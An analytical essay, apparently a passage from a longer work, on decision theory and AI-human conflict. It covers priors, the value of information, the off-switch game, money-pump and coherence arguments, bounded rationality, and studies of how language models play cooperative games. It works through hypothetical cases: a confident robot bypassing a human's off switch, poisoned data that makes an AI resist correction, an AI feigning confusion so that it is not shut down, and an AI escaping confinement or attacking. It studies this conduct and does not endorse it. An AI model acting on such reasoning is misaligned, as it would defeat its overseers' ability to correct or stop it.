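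Goldstein gives a reason to doubt that an AI would start out as trusting as t = 0.2. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that wars between people often stay limited because both sides recognise the same natural stopping places, such as a coastline. AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians, so it could be harder for either side to tell where the other would stop.

### What flawless reasoning leaves open

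In the example, the AI's starting figure of 0.2 did as much to decide the outcome as the message did. Statisticians call such a figure a prior, the probability an agent gives a claim before it sees new evidence. A Bayesian reasoner is one that keeps its probabilities consistent with one another and revises them by conditionalization. When it learns p, its new probability for any claim h is

P(h and p) / P(p)

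where both probabilities are the ones it had before. This formula determines how to revise a prior but not which prior to begin with.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the decision theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet a few coherence conditions, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. Those probabilities measure the agent's own degrees of belief, and another agent can meet the same conditions with different probabilities.

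Suppose a second AI reads the same hostile message but starts with t = 0.1. By the same calculation, its probability rises to about 0.36, so it holds back while the first AI attacks. Neither has made an error. More evidence may lead them to the same decision. After a second independent message, the second AI is at about 0.74 and the first at about 0.86, and both attack. An AI that started at 0.01 would need three such messages before it attacked, and one that started at exactly 0 would never change its mind, because the formula would always give 0.

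Agents can also disagree about what a piece of evidence supports. A coherent AI might treat a reassuring message from humans, which would calm most readers, as evidence of a planned attack. It might think that humans are twice as likely to send reassurances if they are planning an attack, because they would want it off its guard. If it initially gave an attack a probability of 0.2, three such messages would raise that to 0.67. This reasoning is not absurd, since humans would have a similar reason to discount the good behaviour of an AI that expected to grow stronger.

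One could object that an AI this suspicious isn't rational. On the logical view of probability, which the economist John Maynard Keynes defended, how probable the evidence makes a claim depends only on what the claim and the evidence mean, so reasoners with the same evidence should agree. If that is right, rationality requires more than coherence, and some of these AIs are making a mistake. But the optimist's premise would still fail, because Jill's evidence supported the wrong pill however well she read it. Two ideal reasoners with the same misleading evidence would reach the same false conclusion. In practice, Goldstein expects humans and AIs to analyse data in different ways, which could lead them to disagree about each other's intentions and about who would win a war.

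### When it pays to check first

A natural reply is that a rational AI would check before doing anything drastic. The statistician I. J. Good proved a supporting result in 1967. If an agent can learn something relevant to its choice without giving anything up, it never expects to do worse by learning it first, and often expects to do better.

The proof rests on a simple idea. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each possible result. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act to cover them all. The first agent could always ignore the result and choose that same act, so its expected utility can't be lower:

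sum over results of P(result) × (value of the best act given that result) ≥ value of the best single act

The two sides are equal only if the same act would be best whatever the result. Torsell traces the idea to before Good, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the AI that puts the probability of a human attack at 0.56 could run such a check, and that it was free and perfectly reliable. If the check shows that humans are going to wage total war, the AI will do the same and get 0.1. If not, it will hold back and get 0.4. Its expected payoff from checking is about 0.23, compared with 0.19 for attacking at once, so it should check.

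But the difference is only about 0.04. If checking would take a week, and losing surprise would outweigh that difference, the rational choice is to attack without checking. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that information is "free" only if getting it involves no loss of any kind, including lost time and opportunities. In a crisis these losses may be large, and each side may believe that the other is about to move.

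Good's result also requires that gathering information not change what the agent is trying to learn about. This condition can easily fail in a standoff. An AI that broke into military networks to find out whether humans were planning an attack might cause them to plan one.

Even when checking uses no resources, it is only better in expectation, and the agent calculates that expectation from its own beliefs. If the AI at t = 0.2 trusts the source of its messages, it expects a payoff of 0.322 from reading them and 0.320 from not reading them, so it reads them. But if someone is selecting the messages so that a hostile one always arrives, the AI will always attack. If the real probability that humans are hostile is 0.2, its average payoff is then 0.26, which is 0.06 less than if it hadn't read the messages. This is consistent with Good's proof, which doesn't cover an agent that is wrong about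 its source.

Philosophers have also proposed cases in which a rational agent should refuse free information. In one of Ahmed and Salow's examples, the hand of an unmarked clock can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance narrows it down to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the number seems more likely to be even, but it is odd. At every position, a glance makes the wrong answer seem more likely. A bet on that answer that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar would look good after the glance but would always lose. Someone who knew this beforehand would do better not to look.

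The example depends on the disputed claim that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. If they could tell, they would work out where the hand was. Other objections to Good's principle rely on different assumptions. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good assumed the agent is certain it will update correctly, and that an agent without this certainty may be rationally required to turn down free information. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that some inquiries are biased even for agents who respond rationally to evidence. The usual defence of Good's principle, which Wheeler sets out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that learning is not really free in the apparent exceptions.

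Neth's point seems the most relevant to AI. An AI that suspected that certain messages would corrupt its reasoning could have good reason not to read them. It would then be harder to deceive but also harder to correct, because it might refuse to read true warnings along with false ones.

### When an AI would let a human decide

An AI with poor data would do less harm if it let a better-informed human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have reason to do so. In the game, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

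Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the human, and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which it is, and will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As in Good's theorem, the human's decision gives the robot free information about whether the action is good. If the off switch worked at random, it would give no such information, and the robot would have no reason to want it.

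Real humans make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any pattern of human error. The value of waiting then comes from two terms:

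Waiting = P(good) × P(human allows it, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(human allows it, if bad) × average loss

Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, the stakes are still +10 and −10, and the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8. Waiting for the human is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10, or about 9.4, so the robot does better to bypass the human. If the stakes are equal and the human is equally likely to err in either direction, the robot prefers to act without asking when its confidence that the action is good exceeds the probability that the human chooses correctly.

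Before asking, the robot thinks there is a 4.95 per cent chance that the action is good and the human wrongly stops it, and a 0.95 per cent chance that the action is bad and the human rightly stops it. So if the human objects by pressing the switch, the robot will still think the action is about 84 per cent likely to be good. If its initial confidence that the action was good had been 0.6, the same objection would have reduced that figure to about 7 per cent.

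The calculation does not depend on where the robot's confidence came from. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure only because someone has been selecting its data, and an unbiased reading would make it 60 per cent sure. By its own estimate, it gains 0.4 by not asking. On the unbiased figures, acting is worth 2 and waiting for the fallible human is worth 5.5, so it loses 3.5. The more confident the bad data makes the robot, the less willing it is to accept correction. Someone who wanted to cause trouble could also lower its estimate of the value of waiting, by feeding it evidence that its operators were incompetent.

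Higher stakes make the robot more cautious. If a bad action did 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that was 99 per cent sure would wait, and it would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure to act without asking. This gives some protection against catastrophic errors, but only if the robot recognises that a catastrophe is possible, and bad data may hide that possibility too.

Designers could partly solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. But a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and get little done, as Wängberg and colleagues note. Uncertainty about facts matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a robot could know exactly what the human wants but lack some fact she knows, and so choose a course she can see is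 disastrous. Like the adviser who knows where the miners are, she can help only if the robot thinks she might know something it doesn't.

### False beliefs and wrong goals

The robot in the off-switch game has the right goal but is unsure how to achieve it. Limited data can also leave an AI with the wrong goal, because more than one goal may fit everything that happens in training. The AI may learn one that produces the behaviour its designers intended in training but different behaviour in new surroundings. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and Goldstein counts it among the technical barriers to alignment, along with the difficulty of defining a reward that exactly matches the intended goal. A simple example is the agent that kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

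Suppose the greenhouse AI learned its job from camera images in greenhouses where the only red things were ripe tomatoes. One such AI might come to want tomatoes, and another might come to want as much red as possible in front of the camera. They would behave identically in training. In a new greenhouse with a shelf of red plastic tomatoes, both might fill the beds with the plastic ones, the first because it mistakes them for real tomatoes and the second because they are red.

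We can tell the two AIs apart by giving them accurate information. If someone explains that the tomatoes are plastic, the first will throw them out because they don't serve its goal, but the second will keep them because it already has what it wants. The second may agree that the tomatoes are plastic and that its owner wanted something to eat. Its beliefs are correct, and its behaviour is rational given its goal.

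The off-switch argument doesn't help with the second AI. When a human reaches for the switch, the first AI has reason to think it has made a mistake. The second AI also gets evidence about what humans want, but it doesn't care about that, and being switched off threatens the amount of red. If it is clever enough, it may also see that pretending to have been confused about plastic would keep it running. An apology and a corrected planting plan would then be weak evidence that it had only held a false belief.

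The distinction between a wrong goal and a false belief depends partly on design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot a single fixed aim, to do what is best for the human, and treat everything more specific as a belief about what that involves. What would otherwise have been a wrong goal, such as putting red things in front of the camera, in effect becomes a false belief about what the owner wants, which evidence can correct. But engineers would still have to make sure that training gave the robot this aim and not another that fitted the same data.

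### When ignorance keeps the peace

Misleading data can make an AI either more or less aggressive. In Goldstein's game, an AI that initially thought a human attack was 60 per cent likely would wage total war. If it then received a reassuring message that was five times as likely to come from peaceful humans as from hostile ones, its estimate would fall to about 23 per cent and it would hold back, whether or not the message was true. Humans can also be falsely reassured about an AI. They might connect it to a power grid or a laboratory when more accurate information would have led them to refuse.

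It is also unclear how often a capable AI would be badly misled. It could compare many sources, notice contradictions and remember which reports had turned out to be false. It would probably make fewer mistakes than people do on most questions, so an optimist can fairly say that premise four would often be true. But the most important question in a standoff is what the other side intends, and the evidence about that comes largely from people who may have reason to bluff. Generally better judgment would also make an AI more confident, and so less inclined to ask a human when it was wrong.

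Whether accurate data makes people safer depends on what the AI wants. Better information removes a source of terrible mistakes if the AI cares about people, but it may remove the only thing stopping an indifferent AI from attacking them. In the version of Saklakov's model where attacks can fail, an AI with g = 0.99 and p = 0.01 attacks only if its chance of winning is above about 51 per cent. If its real chance is 90 per cent but it believes the chance is 30 per cent, it does not attack, but it would if someone corrected the mistake. One approach to safe shutdown that Wängberg and colleagues list relies on similar ignorance. Designers would build an agent that could never learn that shutdown was possible, so that it would not resist. This would be harder to arrange the more the AI understood about its own situation.

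## Whether an advanced AI must be rational at all

The AIs discussed so far act rationally on their goals and beliefs, even when those goals are bad or those beliefs are false. The fifth premise of the optimistic argument is that an advanced AI would be rational. Pessimists usually need this premise too, because the AI they fear seizes resources whenever doing so raises its expected utility.

The best-known argument that an advanced AI must be rational is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, and an advanced AI would not leave itself open to this. On this view, it would maximise expected utility, or at least act as if it did.

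### Draining an agent with circular preferences

Suppose an AI that runs a greenhouse prefers plum tomatoes to beefsteaks, beefsteaks to cherry tomatoes, and cherry tomatoes to plums. It will pay a dollar to swap its seedlings for a kind it prefers. It starts with plum seedlings and $100, and a dealer makes it three offers.

| Offer | Seedlings afterwards | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry for plum, plus $1 | Cherry | $99 |
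| Beefsteak for cherry, plus $1 | Beefsteak | $98 |
| Plum for beefsteak, plus $1 | Plum | $97 |

The AI preferred what it got in each swap, but it now has the seedlings it started with and $3 less. After 33 rounds, it has the same seedlings and $1.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) investigates whether such cases show that rational preferences must conform to expected utility theory. The agent in these cases pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. People can like any pizza toppings, but circular preferences are a problem whatever they are about.

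### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent can avoid circular preferences and still not be an expected-utility maximiser. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions that together are enough to make it one. The conditions concern preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
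- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, but not when that chance is large enough.

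The theorem is that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything, and it could value either paperclips or human welfare. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of language models, notes that "rational preferences" sometimes means only preferences that are complete and transitive.

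### The missing theorem

To apply this result to advanced AI, we need a link between the four conditions and exploitation. Many writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems" that supposedly provide one, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cite and found that none does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro that overlooked completeness and continuity, and quotes a later author who still wrote that any agent without a consistent utility function "is exploitable in some sense".

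Money-pump arguments remain, but their assumptions are debatable, and the argument for completeness is especially weak. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

An agent with this gap might start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But unlike the greenhouse AI, it did not prefer what it was getting at either swap, so it could have refused. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. If its strict preferences are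 transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses, the policy never requires it to act against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume complete preferences, so they don't work against this agent either.

One reply is that such an agent may come to look like a maximiser anyway. Once it gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as if the album were worth at least as much, and each later choice fills in more of its ranking. This may be right, but the final ranking depends on the order of the offers, so nobody could predict it from the agent's intelligence.

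Preferential gaps could matter for safety because they could remove an AI's reason to resist shutdown. Saklakov's AI prefers running to being shut down, so it will give up resources to remove the risk of shutdown. An AI with a preferential gap between those two futures would not have that reason. It could still attack, though, because an agent with no preference between two options may choose either. Its designers would also need to give it a rule, such as never giving up resources to change the outcome unless the new outcome is better.

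*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI requires incomplete preferences because a single precise utility function does not realistically describe what humans want. The paper also calls for lexicographic utilities, which rank outcomes by one consideration first and use a second only to break ties. An AI that put accepting shutdown first would not resist shutdown for any amount of extra output, whereas an aversion worth 900 steps of reward was outweighed once the gain was large enough.

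An AI of this kind violates continuity. The drawback is that it would give up all its useful work to reduce its chance of resisting shutdown from one in a billion to one in two billion. But this isn't a sure loss like the greenhouse AI's, because the AI gets the lower chance in return.

### How much exploitation would matter

An AI with circular preferences loses nothing until someone takes advantage of them. To do that, the dealer has to know about the circle, have the right seedlings and want the AI's money. A swindler could still exploit a perfectly coherent AI through threats or false reports.

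Successful organisations can have circular preferences. Suppose a company's three directors are deciding whether to invest in chips, robots or power stations. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers robots, then power, then chips, and the third prefers power, then chips, then robots. By two votes to one, the board prefers chips to robots, robots to power, and power to chips. Many companies in highly competitive markets still let their boards decide by majority vote, presumably because circular preferences rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

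An AI with circular preferences might not want to remove that flaw from its successor. The greenhouse AI could break the circle by building a successor that prefers plum tomatoes to cherry tomatoes. But that successor would pay to replace cherry seedlings with plum ones, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse.

These points make perfect coherence unlikely, but they don't remove all the pressure towards it. An AI that wasted money on every transaction would lose customers, and its developers would notice. This pressure should be strongest in situations an AI meets often and weakest in those it has never met, which might well include a chance to overthrow humanity.

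### Whether coherence predicts anything

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if we knew an advanced AI would be perfectly coherent, this would tell us almost nothing about what it would do. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the agent would take after each possible history, and 0 to every other action. The agent maximises this function, so even a robot that lies on the floor twitching is an expected-utility maximiser, though it has no plans to acquire resources. The greenhouse AI also counts as coherent if we suppose it wanted cherry seedlings at ten o'clock, beefsteaks at eleven and plums at noon.

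Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* both accept that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour. But Grace thinks the argument should be about probabilities. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but the agent's internal preferences may be different, and they may conflict.

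In one of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes they can't attend. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wants the owner to have a good membership and more money, both it and its makers have reason to correct its behavior. It is more likely to become a better shopper than to start valuing useless upgrades for their own sake. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively, and so at least weakly towards danger. Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years.

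Another reply to Shah is that developers train AI systems on results. An AI that goes round in circles gets poor results, so training should make it better at steering towards outcomes. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it depends on how developers train their systems and little on the theorem. An AI could meet all four of the theorem's conditions while caring only about how it acts, not about what happens afterwards.

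Researchers also dispute whether more intelligent systems are more coherent in practice, partly because they use "coherent" in different ways. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises a paper from the AI company Anthropic for defining coherence so that a rock counts as extremely coherent, as does a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. Neither has preferences that anyone could exploit, so coherence in that sense has little to do with money pumps.

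### Why no machine can always find the best option

Even an AI with perfectly coherent preferences would have to work out which option was best. Suppose it faces ten options at each step of a plan and can check a billion billion plans per second. It could check every 20-step plan in under two minutes, but checking every 30-step plan would take about 32,000 years.

Clever methods avoid much of this work, but they have limits. In 1981, the mathematicians Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that for a version of chess played on boards of any size, the time needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with the width of the board. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead with only partial information is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer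 can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem of this kind, though nobody has proved it.

These results are about how hard it is to find the best choice, so they apply to any machine that always makes that choice, even one that doesn't use expected utility. They don't show that every problem is hard. An AI could also simplify its picture of the world until it could find the best option within that picture, at the risk of leaving out something important. And an AI doesn't need to make the best choice every time to defeat people, since chess programs beat every human champion without playing perfectly.

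Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a theory of choice for agents with limited time, information and computing power. Economists now call this bounded rationality. For example, someone selling a house doesn't know every offer they might receive, so they set a price they would accept and sell to the first buyer who meets it. They raise the price if good offers come easily and lower it if no one meets it. Simon later called this satisficing. Agents with bounded rationality also consider only a few options and use rules of thumb, such as a chess player's habit of protecting the queen.

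### A satisficer and a maximiser consider attacking

Suppose two AIs each run a group of factories and care only about output. One is a maximiser, which compares all its options and picks the one with the highest expected output. The other is a satisficer, which takes the first option it finds with an expected output of at least 80. The satisficer first considers carrying on as before, then attacking humans, then negotiating for better supplies. The figures below are illustrative.

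| Situation | Carry on | Attack | Negotiate | Maximiser | Satisficer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good supplies, weak humans | 100 | 150 | 110 | Attacks | Carries on |
| Poor supplies, strong humans | 60 | 85 | 95 | Negotiates | Attacks |

When supplies are good, the satisficer never considers attacking, so humans are safe from it even though it doesn't care about them. When supplies are poor, it finds that attacking is good enough and stops looking, so it starts a war that the maximiser would have avoided. If it had considered negotiating first, there would have been no war. Whether humans are safe from it therefore depends on what it counts as good enough and on the order in which it considers its options.

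The standard may also change. If the satisficer adjusts it as Simon's house seller does, a long run of good results could raise it from 80 to 120. Carrying on with an output of 100 would then no longer be enough, and in the first situation the satisficer would attack too. Even a satisficer with a modest standard might use drastic methods. If it thought of building a maximiser to run the factories, it might accept that plan because the output would be more than sufficient.

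### Mistakes that start wars and mistakes that prevent them

Limited rationality can protect people from an AI with dangerous goals. The AI may never work out that more energy or a backup copy of itself would help it, and it may lack the persistence to carry out a long plan. If it wants to prepare for war one week and to trade the next, it will waste much of what it gathers.

But avoiding a war can also take careful reasoning. In the game Goldstein describes, total war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to wage it. Suppose the AI starts with a 5 per cent probability that humans are planning total war, then intercepts the same kind of hostile message as before. Most such messages would be false alarms, so a rational AI raises its probability only to about 21 per cent and holds back. An AI that treats every warning as real attacks, and in about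 four out of five such cases the humans weren't planning total war.

Deterrence has the same weakness. The first greenhouse AI didn't flood the neighbour's cellar because the neighbour might cut off its water. A greenhouse AI that considered only the immediate effect on its tomatoes would flood the cellar and then lose the crop. Bargaining with such an AI could be just as hard for humans. A promise of future trade means little to an agent that doesn't plan that far ahead, and an agent whose preferences shift from week to week may not keep its side of a deal.

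Assuming that an AI is rational can be cautious in one model and hopeful in another. Suppose humans hold a hostile AI behind ten locks, one of which is faulty, and the AI has time to attack only one. A highly capable rational AI finds the faulty lock and escapes. An AI that picks a lock at random has a one in ten chance of escaping. Engineers testing whether the locks are good enough should assume the rational AI, because locks that hold it will also hold one that picks at random.

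Now suppose there are no locks, and humans rely on a threat that would make any attack a bad choice for the AI. A rational AI that understands the threat never attacks, but an AI with a 1 per cent chance each month of misjudging the threat and attacking has about a 45 per cent chance of attacking within five years. The rational AI is the best case here, and humans who assumed the AI was rational would be badly unprepared for an attack.

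Saklakov's model mostly uses the rationality assumption to predict conflict, since its AI attacks whenever it would gain by doing so. The economists' argument that both sides would prefer a settlement to a war uses the assumption to predict peace. An economist who defends the assumption only as a precaution against clever AIs therefore gives no reason to rely on it for that second purpose.

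## How current AI models behave in games and in real tasks

Optimists and pessimists are predicting the behaviour of an AI that nobody has built, but researchers have tested how consistently existing AI systems make choices and when they cooperate. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words. If more capable models chose more consistently, that would give some support to the premise that an advanced AI would be rational. The popular claim that a sufficiently rational AI would see the benefits of cooperation implies that models that reason more should cooperate more.

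### Whether a model's preferences fit together

The researchers behind *Utility Engineering* tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, which gave a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. Then they looked for utilities that would fit these probabilities. Each outcome x gets an average utility and a variance, and the model should choose x over y with probability

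P(x over y) = Φ((average of x − average of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for circular preferences like the greenhouse AI's. Choosing at random within each pair would make a quarter of the sets circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, and in 20 small two-step scenarios, the value they put on a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely outcomes.

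These results support the premise that advanced AI would be rational, but the tests were lenient. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent, even though its answer changed whenever they swapped the options. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so their answers don't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

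Consistent preferences need not be good ones. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models tended to rate outcomes in which an AI gains power by force less favourably than smaller ones did, with exceptions. Larger models also put a lower value on futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. The argument for stable goals predicts this, although the study did not find that models resist such changes in practice.

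When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny that it prefers the people of one country to those of another, even though its pooled choices suggest that it does. Its answer to what looks like the same question therefore depends on how the question is asked. The pooled choices may reveal what it really values, and the denial may be a polite response it learned in training. Alternatively, neither answer may reflect a settled preference. The fitted utilities would help predict what the model would do with real power only if the first interpretation is right.

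### A grudge and a missed chance to take turns

Games make it easier to judge choices because the rules fix what each player earns. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 1,224 ten-round games against one another. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 did best, earning about 85 per cent of its highest possible score.

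In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Both players know that the game ends after ten rounds, so under standard theory they should defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so neither player has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first.

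GPT-4 instead cooperated in every round with a copy of itself and with a program that always cooperated, although exploiting that program would have earned it 100 points instead of 80. But against a program that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This resembles the strategy that Nash described. It earned GPT-4 90 points, whereas forgiving the program at once would have earned 72.

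Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving and selfish, but GPT-4 did not exploit the program that always cooperated, as a purely selfish player would have. When they changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, or added cover stories, GPT-4 largely continued to defect once the other player had defected. Information about the other player had more effect. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds when told in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, but it started cooperating again after a defection when told that players sometimes make mistakes. Humans dealing with an AI will make mistakes too, so it matters whether the AI allows for them.

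GPT-4 did worse in a second game. Two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get 0. People often settle into taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated between the two events, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two met only half the time. GPT-4 scored 50 points over ten rounds this way and would have scored 85 by taking turns, so its behaviour looks like an error. It could predict the other player's moves but did not use the prediction. When the researchers asked it to state its prediction before choosing, it coordinated better, including with human players.

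### What step-by-step reasoning does to cooperation

Many models newer than GPT-4 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this makes them more or less cooperative. Their main test was a public goods game in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among the four. If all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each does better by keeping them, whatever the others do.

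GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it work through five or six steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed in a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from each of four companies, with 100 trials for each model and game. The table gives the number of trials in which each model cooperated.

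| Company | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Public goods game: ordinary, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: ordinary, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same, with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

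The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek's V3 rarely cooperated even without extended reasoning. Much of the difference between models must therefore come from something other than the amount of reasoning, and the companies' training methods are an obvious candidate. As a possible explanation, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous, and that reasoning techniques, some of which go back to poker programs, may carry over the habit of treating another player's gain as one's own loss.

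The drop may also come from how the models understood the task. The instructions specified what they would earn but not what to aim for, and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. A model that reasons about such a game has to choose a goal, and a natural guess is to earn as many points as possible for itself. Under that goal, keeping the points in a single round is correct. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of reasoning steps ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". The extra reasoning may thus have changed the model's goal as well as its skill in pursuing it.

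Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mixture of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players it exploited, but the more o1 players there were, the less everyone earned. With two of each, cooperation ended below 50 per cent, because GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose. These results are poor for o1 even judged only by its own points. The models had no information at the start that more rounds would follow, but they did after the first round, and cooperation in the all-o1 groups still never rose much above 20 per cent.

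In another game, a model could give up a small number of its own points to fine a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and o1, a reasoning model, did so in 59. The DeepSeek and Claude models, however, punished more when they reasoned. Any plan to have some AIs stop others from mistreating humans would depend on AIs being willing to give something up for a third party.

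### When the future is long enough to matter

How much a rational player should cooperate depends on how likely it is to meet the other player again. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied this likelihood in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which small models from OpenAI, Google and, in one tournament, Anthropic made nearly 32,000 decisions. Most of the tournaments had 24 players, including simple programs with fixed strategies. After each of the first four phases, high-scoring strategies got more copies and the others got fewer. The researchers told the models to maximise their total score and how likely each match was to end after each round.

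The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. We can use them to work out what a rational player would do against an opponent that cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. The middle columns of the table show the expected score from each strategy. These scores ignore the 30-round cap, which rarely mattered. The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated across all opponents.

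| Chance that the match ends after each round | Score from always cooperating | Score from always defecting | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

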